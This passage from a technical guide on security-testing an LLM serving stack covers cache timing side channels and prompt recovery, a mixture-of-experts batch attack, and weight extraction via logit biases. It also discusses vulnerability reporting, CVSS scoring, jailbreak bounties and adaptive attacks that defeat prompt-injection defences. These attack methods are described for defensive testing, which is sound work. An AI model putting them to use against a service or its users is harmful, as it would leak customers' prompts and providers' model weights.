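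A shared cache can leak information even when it works as designed. Suppose a server reads 10,000 prompt tokens a second, so that a new 5,000-token prompt takes half a second to process. If another customer has recently sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens, the server processes only the remaining 250, which takes 25 milliseconds. Anyone who sends the prompt and gets an unusually quick first token can infer that someone else has used that opening.

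In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this to find out which commercial services shared a cache between customers. They used one account to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider spread requests over several servers. They then used a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a new ending. For comparison, they also timed completely new random prompts. Each answer was limited to one token, so the total response time was the time to first token.

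The researchers collected 250 timings for repeated prompts and 250 for new ones, and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every waiting time, the test compares the share of each group that was faster, and reports the largest gap. If 80 per cent of the repeated prompts but only 10 per cent of the new ones got a first token within 300 milliseconds, the gap would be at least 0.7. They set the threshold so that a provider with no caching would be wrongly flagged at most once in 100 million audits.

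In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated accounts. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as its documentation stated, and so did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results to them, so the audit is a poor guide to what any of these companies does now. The method still works as a test. Its largest version used about 34 million prompt tokens per test, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

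The timing audit can miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens read from its cache, so the researchers knew they had hit it, yet they found no significant difference in timing. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. The timing signal was also fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens but fell towards chance as the length approached zero.

Timing can also reveal the architecture of the provider's model. A server can reuse its cached computation for the start of a prompt with a new ending only if the model processes each token without using later ones. Gu and colleagues concluded from such cache hits that OpenAI's embedding model had this design, known as decoder-only, which OpenAI had not made public.

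### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

Recovering a prompt is much harder than checking a guess. In principle, an attacker could find the first token that produces a cache hit, then try every possible second token, and so on. Gu and colleagues could not make this work on real services. On the server in the example, one more cached token would save only 0.1 milliseconds, which normal network delays would hide. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess is in the cache after the first try. A single mistake also ruins every later guess, since a match has to start at the beginning of the prompt.

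Attacks have done better under laboratory conditions. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reports recovering 91.5 per cent of tokens, with about 215 queries per token. Gu and colleagues object that the attack ran without network delays, relied on knowing what the prompts were like, and cleared the cache between measurements.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the order of responses, so the attacker doesn't have to measure tiny delays. SGLang can sort waiting requests so that those with the longest cached opening go first. An attacker who sends several guesses together can therefore tell which one best matches the cache, because the server answers it out of turn. In simulations with Llama2-13B, the attack had an average success rate of 95 per cent without background knowledge, and 98 per cent when the attacker knew the customer's input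 and wanted the template around it. When the attacker knew the template and wanted the input, the rate was 99 per cent, including partial recoveries. In one such case, 60 requests were enough to find a person's gender, age, weight and height.

These results are compatible with the failure on commercial services. Wu and colleagues knew how their server ordered its queue, while Gu and colleagues had only response times from systems whose design they could not see. The attack also has to finish before the engine evicts the victim's data, so its success depends on how much memory the server has and how many people are using it.

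Guessing is also easier when the cache shares smaller units. If the cache can match single tokens, an attacker can guess them one by one. With vLLM's default blocks, the attacker has to guess every missing token in a block of 16 before the cache matches it. That is infeasible if the whole block is unknown, but if the only unknown part is a four-digit code, there are 10,000 possibilities. The shop should worry most about prompts that put a short secret into a fixed template.

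*CachePrune* (2026) reduces all of these attacks to one yes-or-no question, whether a probe reused cached data. The tester's task is to find out how reliably an ordinary client can answer it, by timing or any other means. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how competing traffic makes timing unreliable. But noisy timings are weak evidence of safety, because an attacker may not need to measure time. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) describes an attacker who counts the scheduler's steps instead, so queueing delays don't blur the result. This works if no other customer's request arrives in the short window around the probe.

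The tester also has to choose the right pair of customers. *Where the Savings Go* points out that cache salting separates accounts but not the users within an account. If the shop sends all its customers' questions through one account with a model provider, two of those customers may share a cache. A test with two provider accounts would miss this, so the tester should also try two customer logins on the shop's own site.

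### When the model itself mixes requests

In most models, the other requests in a batch should change an answer only through rounding. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, can be an exception. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch. If an expert has room for four tokens and six are sent to it, the other two must go to another expert or skip that part of the calculation, which may change the answer.

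Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could exploit the limit on how many tokens each expert processes to change the model's prediction for another user in the same batch. They used what they call a toy setting, so the result shows that the attack is possible, but not that it would succeed on a busy commercial service. The attack also depends on the engine setting such a limit, so a tester should check for one first. The tester can then compare a request's log-probabilities when the other requests in its batch all compete for the same experts and when they don't.

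A configuration mistake can make an image classifier's result for one request depend on other requests. Many classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each feature. During training, the average comes from the current batch, but in service it should be a fixed number saved from training. If a developer leaves the classifier in training mode, a feature with a value of 6 becomes 1 in a batch whose average is 5, and −2 in a batch whose average is 8. The label for one customer's photograph could then depend on which other photographs were in the same batch. To check for this, the tester sends the same photograph with several very different sets of other photographs and compares its scores, which should agree apart from rounding.

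## Rating, reporting and repairing faults in the serving software

A tester who finds a fault in the serving software usually depends on someone else to repair it. The shop's staff can change their server's settings, but the engine's maintainers control its code. The maintainers have never seen the shop's server, so the report has to contain everything they need to reproduce the failure.

### What goes into a report

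Suppose the shop runs vLLM with prompt embeddings turned on, and the tester finds that a request containing only embeddings shuts the server down. This is CVE-2026-55514, one of the crashes described earlier. A short report might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | vLLM 0.23.0, Qwen2.5-VL, prompt embeddings on, the type and number of GPUs, the full start-up command |
| Smallest input | One completions request with a short embedding and no text, attached as a file |
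| Success rate | 10 crashes in 10 attempts, each on a freshly started server |
| Boundary crossed | One customer can stop the service for all the others |
| Impact | All unfinished answers lost, and no service until someone restarts the server |
| Proposed repair | Upgrade to 0.24.0, and keep prompt embeddings off until then |

To find the smallest input that still causes the crash, the tester removes parts of the request one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the crash in place. The report on the recovered-token crash, republished by OSV, includes a script that starts the engine core without any other helper program. A report of a fault that depends on timing needs the full event trace, the server load and the failure rate per attempt.

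The boundary entry shows who can harm whom. The crash would matter much less if only an administrator could send the request, since an administrator can already switch the server off.

Careless wording in an advisory can mislead readers about a fault's severity. In GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, the entry for this crash still begins with instructions from the reporting form, including a sample sentence about an attacker running arbitrary code, although the fault only stops the server.

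### Telling the maintainers, and everyone downstream

vLLM's developers ask people to report vulnerabilities privately through GitHub. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes what happens next. A small team assesses the report, works with the maintainers on a fix and prepares an advisory with the person who found the fault. The project then releases the fixed version and publishes the advisory, with as little time as possible between them. A tester working for the shop needs its permission to send the report, so the rules of engagement should cover this, and the report should contain no customer data.

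Most advisories have a CVE identifier, which lets different organisations refer to the same fault by one name. GitHub can assign these identifiers, and it assigned CVE-2026-44222 to the typed-placeholder crash.

Many operators get vLLM from another company that packages it. Red Hat includes it in three products, and NVD's record for CVE-2026-56340, the missing check on prompt embeddings, lists one of them as affected and two as unaffected. Packagers can also add a repair to an older version, so the version number may not show whether a server is vulnerable. vLLM may also be included in a package with a different name. Chainguard's *CGA-4hc5-wr4j-2mx3* lists a package of LMCache as affected by a vLLM fault, presumably because the package includes vLLM.

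In *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, Sidhpurwala (2025) announced a scheme to give some packagers early notice of faults. At the time, it was open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. An organization that installs vLLM itself would learn of a fault at the same time as attackers, who can read the repair in the public code. Sometimes the details are published before any repair is ready. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) recorded a denial-of-service fault in vLLM 0.19.0 with a public exploit and a fix still awaiting acceptance.

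### Calculating a severity score

Advisories usually give a CVSS score from 0 to 10. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* contains the formulas for version 3.1. For a fault whose direct effects stay within the vulnerable system, they are

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)].

The first formula covers how the attacker reaches the system (*AV*), how complex the attack is (*AC*), what privileges it requires (*PR*) and whether another user has to do something (*UI*). The second covers the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score is their sum, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth.

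FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* assigns a number to each possible answer. For a simple crash over the network, *AV* is 0.85, *AC* is 0.77, *UI* is 0.85 and *A* is 0.56. *C* and *I* are zero because the attacker neither reads nor changes any data. The impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.

If the attacker needs an ordinary account, *PR* is 0.62, and the score is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 + 3.595 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

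If the attacker needs no account, *PR* is 0.85, and the score is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, so the account decides whether the crash is medium or high.

OSV lists the typed-placeholder crash at 6.5, a score that assumes the attacker has low privileges, although the description refers to "unauthenticated" prompts. Either could be right, depending on the server, because vLLM accepts requests from anyone who can reach it unless the operator sets an API key. An operator can use the CVSS environmental score to replace the published values with ones that fit its own system. If the shop's server requires no key, its score should be 7.5.

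The version of CVSS can also change the rating. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) gives the embeddings crash 6.5 (medium) under version 3 and 7.1 (high) under version 4. Version 4 replaced version 3's formula with a table of scores based on experts' comparisons of vulnerabilities. A company that promises to fix every high-severity fault within a month would have to say which version it means.

Assessors can also disagree about the harm. NVD scored the missing check on prompt embeddings 7.5, assuming that an attacker without an account could cause a crash but no other harm. The GitHub advisory in OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) scored it 8.8, assuming that the attacker needed an account but could also have a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. A tester should therefore publish the individual answers along with the score.

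### What the score misses about wrong answers

GitLab's list includes CVE-2026-73558, a vLLM fault that can give the last user in a batch part or all of the first user's answer. NixOS's *CVE-2026-73558* shows a score of 5.3, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. But the last user also gets a wrong answer to their own question, which is a loss of integrity. Rating the integrity impact as high would raise the score to 6.8, still below the score for a fault that only lets a stranger crash the server.

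Other faults that affect answers score even lower. vLLM once used a predictable hash to identify cached blocks, so an attacker could interfere with later responses by writing prompts that made the engine reuse the wrong block. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) gives this fault a severity score of 2.6. The attack was complex and needed another user to act, and the assessor judged the effect on integrity low.

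The CVSS base score doesn't include how many answers a fault corrupts or how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day. A two-hour crash might prevent about 80 answers, and the staff would notice almost at once. A cache fault that makes 3 per cent of answers wrong would produce 900 wrong answers in 30 days, and the shop might find out only when customers complained. The tester should report the expected number of wrong answers with the CVSS score, and say whether any log or alarm would reveal them.

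### OWASP's proposal for AI systems

OWASP is developing a scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with tools. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. It starts with a CVSS version 4 score, *B*, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*.

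*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. *T* is 1 if attackers already use the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the vulnerability is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

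The embeddings crash has *B* = 7.1, *T* = 0.97 and no mitigations. It scores 7.7 if the shop's assistant only answers questions and has a factor sum of 2, and 8.8 if the assistant can also issue refunds and has a factor sum of 6. In the second assistant, a silent wrong answer with a base score of 3.0 would rise to 7.1, from low to high severity. That seems sensible, since a wrong answer could lead to a wrong refund.

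However, the formula ranks the two faults in the same order as CVSS if both affect the same assistant and have the same *F*, *T* and *M*. An assessor can reverse the order only by scoring the factors, threat or mitigations differently for each fault. None of the ten factors measures whether anyone would notice the failure, although one covers how well people can trace the agent's decisions.

The mitigation factor for strong mitigations is 0.67, which lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, or medium. OWASP describes this value as provisional and advises against averaging scores or ranking faults by small differences within a severity band.

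### Upgrading, and what to do until then

The usual repair for a fault in the engine's code is an upgrade. Version 0.24.0 of vLLM fixes the embeddings and recovered-token crashes and includes the earlier fix for typed placeholders. Upgrading can also change rounding, default settings and the handling of chat templates, so the shop has to repeat its ordinary quality tests.

An upgrade doesn't guarantee that the repair is complete. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) records a third fault in vLLM, which appeared after the developers had turned prompt embeddings off by default and then added the missing check on tensor positions. PyTorch controls the check with a single switch for the whole process. vLLM turned the switch on, loaded the tensor and then returned the switch to its earlier setting. But if a request contained two embeddings, vLLM loaded them at the same time, and it could turn the check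 off after loading the first, just before it loaded the second. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

If the shop can't upgrade at once, it can turn the affected feature off. This has no downside if no customer uses the feature, but the fault stays in the software and will be exposed again if someone turns the feature back on. The shop can also restrict access, as Red Hat recommends for the gRPC interface involved in the recovered-token crash.

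vLLM's *Security* warns that an API key protects only some of the server's web addresses. Others let anyone who can reach the server run the model or pause it, and in some configurations change its weights. The gRPC interface has no authentication at all. vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy (another server) in front of the engine to let through only requests to the addresses that customers need. Someone has to maintain that list, and a new feature won't work until its addresses are added.

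### Checking what the server accepts

To stop a customer from forging a role marker, the server should encode the text of each message as ordinary text and add the template's control tokens separately, by number. Yang and colleagues found that the standard setting for encoding text this way misses control tokens in many models. A message that contains a marker's spelling becomes slightly longer after the repair, because several ordinary tokens replace one control token. Developers also have to keep genuine markers for earlier tool calls and written reasoning, or the model may misread the conversation history.

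For images, the filter should inspect the final pixels that the model receives, because steps other than resizing can also change them. GitLab's list includes a fault in which vLLM ignored the rotation recorded in a photograph's file, so the model received it sideways, and another in which converting a partly transparent picture made hidden elements visible. In a similar fault with audio, vLLM averaged all the channels of a recording equally, while the international standard gives them different weights, so the model could receive sounds that a listener would barely notice.

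To check the final version, the filter has to wait until the software has prepared the file. A small copy may also lack details that a moderator would want to see, so the shop may have to check both the original and the copy. This roughly doubles the filter's work on images.

Checking shapes and token numbers usually takes little computation. The server can compare each token number with the size of the vocabulary, count the placeholders against the attached files and confirm that a tensor's positions fit its stated size. PyTorch leaves its own tensor check off by default for speed, so the check takes some time, but the advisories give no measurements. An invalid value should end only the request that contains it. GitLab lists three places in vLLM's code for structured output where an error in one request stopped the whole engine.

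Limits on size and time protect the server from requests that are valid but too expensive. These are some of vLLM's defaults:

| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Download of one remote media file | 256 MB |
| Decoded image | About 179 million pixels |
| Compressed audio file | 25 MB |
| Decoded audio | 10 minutes |
| Expanded embedding | 2 GiB |
| Separate answers to one request | 16,384 |

A server may need more than one limit on the same audio file. In the earlier example, a 25 MB recording expanded to 800 MB because it lasted almost three and a half hours. A ten-minute limit caps the expanded size at about 38 MB at the same sampling rate, but a customer with an 11-minute recording then has to split it.

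Some defaults are too generous for a public service. vLLM's default lets a single request ask for 16,384 answers, which at 200 tokens each would produce about 3.3 million tokens. Its developers suggest a limit of 64 or 128. The shop also needs to cap simultaneous requests and total memory, because limits on single requests don't limit the server's total load. Ten embeddings of 2 GiB each, for example, still need 20 GiB. Rate limits help, but OWASP notes that they may be unsuitable for systems such as emergency dispatch, where blocking a legitimate request could be dangerous.

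### Separating customers' caches

Cache separation keeps one customer from learning what another asked, but it makes the server repeat work it could otherwise reuse. The simplest method gives each customer a different salt, which prevents any reuse between customers, even of the shop's system message. If that message has 2,000 tokens and a customer's first question has 100, the server must process 2,100 tokens instead of about 100.

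Separating the cache by account lowers throughput by an amount that depends on how much customers had been sharing it. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured this on fully loaded vLLM servers. Separation kept 95 per cent of the throughput of unrestricted sharing on one workload, and 80 per cent on another with more reuse between accounts. To serve the same traffic, an operator would need about 5 per cent more hardware in the first case and 25 per cent more in the second.

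Other methods separate only some of the data. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) introduces SafeKV, which tries to detect sensitive blocks and isolates only those. Its protection depends on the detector recognising everything a customer would want to keep private.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that records which user created each cached opening, flags openings that several users share suspiciously and stops further sharing. Because it blocks only later sharing, an attacker's first correct guess might still reveal something. The system also turns isolation on only when cached and uncached requests have clearly different response times. Pennas and colleagues found that the difference was larger for long prompts and large models, and almost disappeared on busy servers. Isolating selectively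 saves work, but it may not protect against an attacker who counts the scheduler's steps instead of measuring time.

A server can also keep sharing its cache but hide the time saved. Delaying every cached answer to match the slowest uncached ones would hide it, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that indiscriminate delays cancel the cache's speed advantage. Sun and Xiao instead estimate when each request's first token would have been ready without the cached data, and hold the token until about then. The customer waits longer, but the GPU can use the saved time for other requests.

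| Method | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Salt for each account | 95% or 80% of throughput | Unrestricted sharing |
| Isonomy, predicted release times | 98% of throughput | Unrestricted sharing |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency | Isolation of each user |
| SafeKV | Up to 2.66 times the throughput | Full isolation |

The last two rows show the best cases the researchers report and use a different comparison from the first two, so the table doesn't rank the methods. At full load, Isonomy also increased the 90th-percentile time to first token by up to 0.25 seconds.

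Isonomy isolates every request, even from others in the same account. That would suit the shop, which might send all its customers' questions through one account with a model provider. When Sun and Xiao separated the cache only by account, an attacker inside the victim's account picked the right prompt out of eight in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. With Isonomy, the attacker did no better than measurement noise.

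That protection works only if customers can't detect how much work the server is doing for others. Sun and Xiao tested this on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent either a very long prompt or a short one and checked whether the response times of other small requests changed. They found no difference beyond noise. An operator with a single GPU can't count on the same result, because one long prompt could noticeably delay every other customer's requests.

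The code that separates customers' caches can also have faults. GitLab lists one in which vLLM applied the customer's salt to the first step of a conversation but not to the steps after a tool call, so those steps went into the shared cache. In another, an unusual salt passed vLLM's loose check and then crashed the engine when LMCache rejected it. Salts also don't repair a cache that returns stale data, because they control which blocks match, not what the blocks contain.

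A tester can't rely on the version number here either. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists the cache timing leak as affecting vLLM versions before 0.9.0, but *Governing the KV Cache* reports that the timing difference was still measurable in 0.26.0, probably because newer versions offer salts but leave it to the operator to use them. The change is clearer in commercial services, where Sun and Xiao report that providers restricted cache sharing to a single account after Gu and colleagues found seven services that shared caches between users.

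### Repairing an interface that reveals too much

Sometimes the engine works as designed but the interface returns too much information. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered part of the weights of commercial models using two ordinary features. One returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers add a bias to any token's score.

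The attack uses the last step of a language model. The model turns a prompt *x* into a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*x*), and multiplies it by a large table of weights to get a score for every token:

*z* = *W* *g*(*x*).

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *h* is 2,000, each prompt produces 100,000 scores, but only 2,000 numbers determine them. An attacker who collects the scores for 2,000 sufficiently different prompts can therefore write the scores for any further prompt as a weighted sum of those. The attacker can find *h* by counting how many prompts it takes before this works. The attacker can also recover the table *W* from the same scores, except for a mixing of its columns that can't be determined from the outputs.

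The interfaces didn't return all the scores, so Carlini and colleagues used the bias to bring other tokens into view. If *b* is the bias added to token *i*, and token *j* has no bias, then

*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ = log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ − *b*.

If the attacker adds a bias of 30 to an unlikely token and its log-probability is then 2 higher than that of token *j*, its score without the bias was 28 lower than *j*'s. The attacker can recover the hidden scores by repeating this for many tokens.

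Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final table of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They found that *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found *h* for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its table would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovered only one layer, so it didn't produce a working copy of any model.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. The general repair is to stop customers from combining log-probabilities with token biases, for instance by returning the log-probabilities from before the bias is applied. Hiding log-probabilities entirely does not rule out the attack. With the bias-only interface that Carlini and colleagues considered, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, which reveals the gap between its score and the top token's, but this takes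 many more queries. Removing either feature also affects honest customers, who use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is and biases to block unwanted words.

OWASP has since included reducing the detail of confidence information among its general controls against input attacks. Even with this route closed, Gu and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had inferred the architecture of an OpenAI model from its cache timings. Providers have changed their models and interfaces, so the original results don't show whether current services still leak weights. A tester can check for the original combination of bias and log-probabilities by sending the same prompt with and without a bias. If the gap between two tokens' reported log-probabilities changes by the size of the bias, a customer can still use the bias to recover hidden scores.

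### Retesting a repair

The tester first repeats the original request or trace on both the old version and the repaired one. The old version should still fail. If it doesn't, the test is no longer triggering the fault, and a clean result on the new version doesn't show that the repair worked. If the fault used to appear in 1 per cent of attempts, the tester needs about 300 clean runs before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, since an unrepaired version would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all.

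The next step is to try close variants, because developers often repair one path to a fault and overlook another. GitLab's list has several examples from vLLM:

- The developers removed memory addresses from error messages in one interface, but a different interface still returned them.
- They added a time limit for preparing text patterns to two grammar libraries but not to a third.
- The limit on decoded audio applied to the speech-to-text interface but not to audio in chat messages.

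The tester should list every interface, file format and library that leads to the repaired code, and try the original input through each.

The tester should also run the variants at the same time, while other customers' requests are in progress. Sending one embedding at a time would not have exposed the incomplete repair in CVE-2026-73557, because the check failed only when two parts of the same request overlapped.

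A repair that rejects bad requests can create a new fault. vLLM keeps records about images in two processes, and these records must match. GitLab describes a fault in which rejecting a request left the records mismatched, so that a later request with the same image stopped the engine. After each rejection, the tester should send the same file again in a valid request and check that the server answers.

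To check whether a repair affects ordinary users, the tester replays a large sample of past questions, images and recordings, and compares the number of rejections, response times, memory use and answers with those from before the repair. If a new size limit rejects 2 per cent of genuine photographs, the shop may prefer a higher limit with fewer simultaneous uploads.

Finally, the developers add the smallest failing input to the tests that run automatically whenever the code changes. The test should check the rule that the fault broke, for example, that the server rejects an invalid token number and then answers the next question. A test that checks only for a particular error message would fail after a harmless change of wording. Many of these tests can run in seconds on the input-checking code alone, without a GPU. Testing for a fault that depends on load requires replaying its full trace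 many times, so the developers may run that test every night, and always before a release.

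## Reporting and reducing weaknesses in the model itself

A model weakness can't be handled like an ordinary software fault, where a developer repairs the code, adds the failing input to the automatic tests and expects it never to fail again. Suppose the tester finds a message that makes the shop's assistant confirm a 30-day return period for an opened kettle in 18 of 20 attempts. The serving code is correct, but the model gives the false answer too much probability, and it probably does the same for many similar messages.

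If 1,000 such messages work 24 per cent of the time on average, blocking a typical one lowers the average to 23.976 per cent. An attacker whose message is blocked can change a few words and try again.

This is also why a model weakness rarely gets a CVE identifier. A CVE entry usually names a product and a range of versions, and operators use it to decide whether to upgrade. The embeddings crash ends at vLLM 0.24.0, but the kettle weakness may not end at any particular version of the model. The next version might confirm the false period less often, or more often because of unrelated training. The weakness may also affect more than one product. Some of the texts that Zou and colleagues found by searching open models also worked on closed ones.

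### Who to tell, and what counts as a vulnerability

The tester reports a model weakness to the model's developer. If the shop rents a hosted model, the provider can change it for every customer at once. If the shop runs a model with public weights, the developer can improve the next release but can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, so the tester may need to report it to several companies, with the shop's permission.

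The report should describe a group of related inputs and give the success rate for the whole group, the model's exact version and the date. It's worth sending the developer only half of the inputs, so that if the developer trains on them, the tester can use the other half to check whether the model learned anything more general than those examples.

Some developers pay for these reports through bounty programmes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. Payment depended on how many of the questions an attack got the model to answer, because Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly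 every question in a field.

Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. One seemed to, but it relied on a software fault that let the server send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much an attack must achieve to count as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) records a high-risk vulnerability when one attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) doesn't consider a defence robust if any attack adapted to it succeeds. The right standard depends on the harm, because someone trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers, while a dishonest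 customer needs only one false promise of a refund.

People also disagree about whether a bad output is a vulnerability at all. nccdavid's advice to treat the model as a potential attacker implies that the vulnerability lies in any application that trusts the model. That view is harder to defend when a provider presents its model's refusals as a safeguard. An ordinary security bounty may exclude model behaviour, so the tester should read its scope before submitting.

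### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make resistance to adversarial inputs a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use inputs designed to make the model err. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

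The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so a tester can't cite a success rate of only 5 per cent as proof that a system complies, but can supply evidence about whether the measures work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties, so guides that give August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems are out of date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical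 devices and machinery. The shop's kettle classifier probably isn't high-risk, but a model that assessed its customers' credit probably would be.

### Training on adversarial inputs

A developer can make a model more robust by attacking it during training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, looks for

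min over θ of the average of [ max over *d* in *S* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *d*), *y*) ].

The inner part searches for a harmful change, as the tester did with the kettle classifier. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the worst change found does less damage. The program repeats both parts for each batch of pictures, because old attacks may no longer work once the weights have changed.

If the inner search takes seven steps, each update needs about eight passes forward and backward through the model instead of one, so a one-day training run takes about eight days.

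Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose a visible crack gives the right label for 90 per cent of kettles, while a faint pattern in the pixels gives the right label for 99 per cent. An attacker can reverse the pattern within the pixel limit but can't add or remove a crack. A classifier with ordinary training would rely on the pattern and label 99 per cent of kettles correctly when not attacked, but none when attacked. One with adversarial training would rely on the crack and label 90 per cent correctly in both cases, so the shop would lose nine points of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

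The protection covers only changes like those in the set *S*, which is why Square Attack could defeat Mądry and colleagues' digit classifiers by concentrating its changes on fewer pixels.

For language models, the inner search is usually too slow to repeat throughout training. Nasr and colleagues note that greedy coordinate gradient takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find one 20-token text, or 256,000 queries for a single training example. Developers often train on attacks prepared in advance instead, which teaches the model to resist those attacks but perhaps few others.

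Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this kind. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. A search adapted to the defence succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Adapted attacks succeeded every time against StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.

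### Voting over noisy copies

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attack, because a better search may find a change to the input that the training search missed. Randomised smoothing gives image classifiers a guarantee against small changes. The server makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. An attacker's small change has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger.

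Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The vote can't change unless the attacker moves the picture by at least

*R* = *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *R* is called the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so with *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

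The formula comes from the worst case, in which the two labels meet at a flat boundary. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the "intact" side, the original picture must be 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary. Moving it a distance *r* towards the boundary lowers the share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*s*).

This share stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*. The share falls no faster with any other boundary shape, so the guarantee holds for every classifier and every attack program.

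The radius is an ℓ₂ distance, and 0.64 is small. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. An attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly across them could change each by about 0.0017, less than half a step in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by 8 steps, an amount common in research, would give a distance of about 12, far outside the guarantee.

The server also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, the operator can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 matching labels, the radius is about 1.6, so 100 times as much computing roughly doubles it. More noise would increase the radius for the same *p*, but it would also hide details such as hairline cracks and cause copies to get different labels. The guarantee is only that small changes won't alter the label, which may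 still be wrong.

This defence doesn't carry over simply to language, because a server can't add a little noise to a word. It could instead blank out random tokens in each copy of a message. Suppose it blanks each token with a probability of 70 per cent, and 90 per cent of the copies still get the same verdict. If an attacker replaces one token, 30 per cent of the copies will contain the replacement. Even if it changed the verdict in all of those, the original verdict would keep at least 60 per cent of the vote. With two replacements, 51 per cent of the copies would contain at least one, so blanking out most of each message would guarantee the verdict against only one changed token.

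The method also suits a filter with two possible verdicts better than a chatbot. Changing a single word may rightly change a chatbot's answer. "I have opened the kettle" and "I have not opened the kettle" should lead to different return periods, so a guarantee that one word never matters would be wrong. Full answers are also hard to vote on because two correct replies rarely use exactly the same words.

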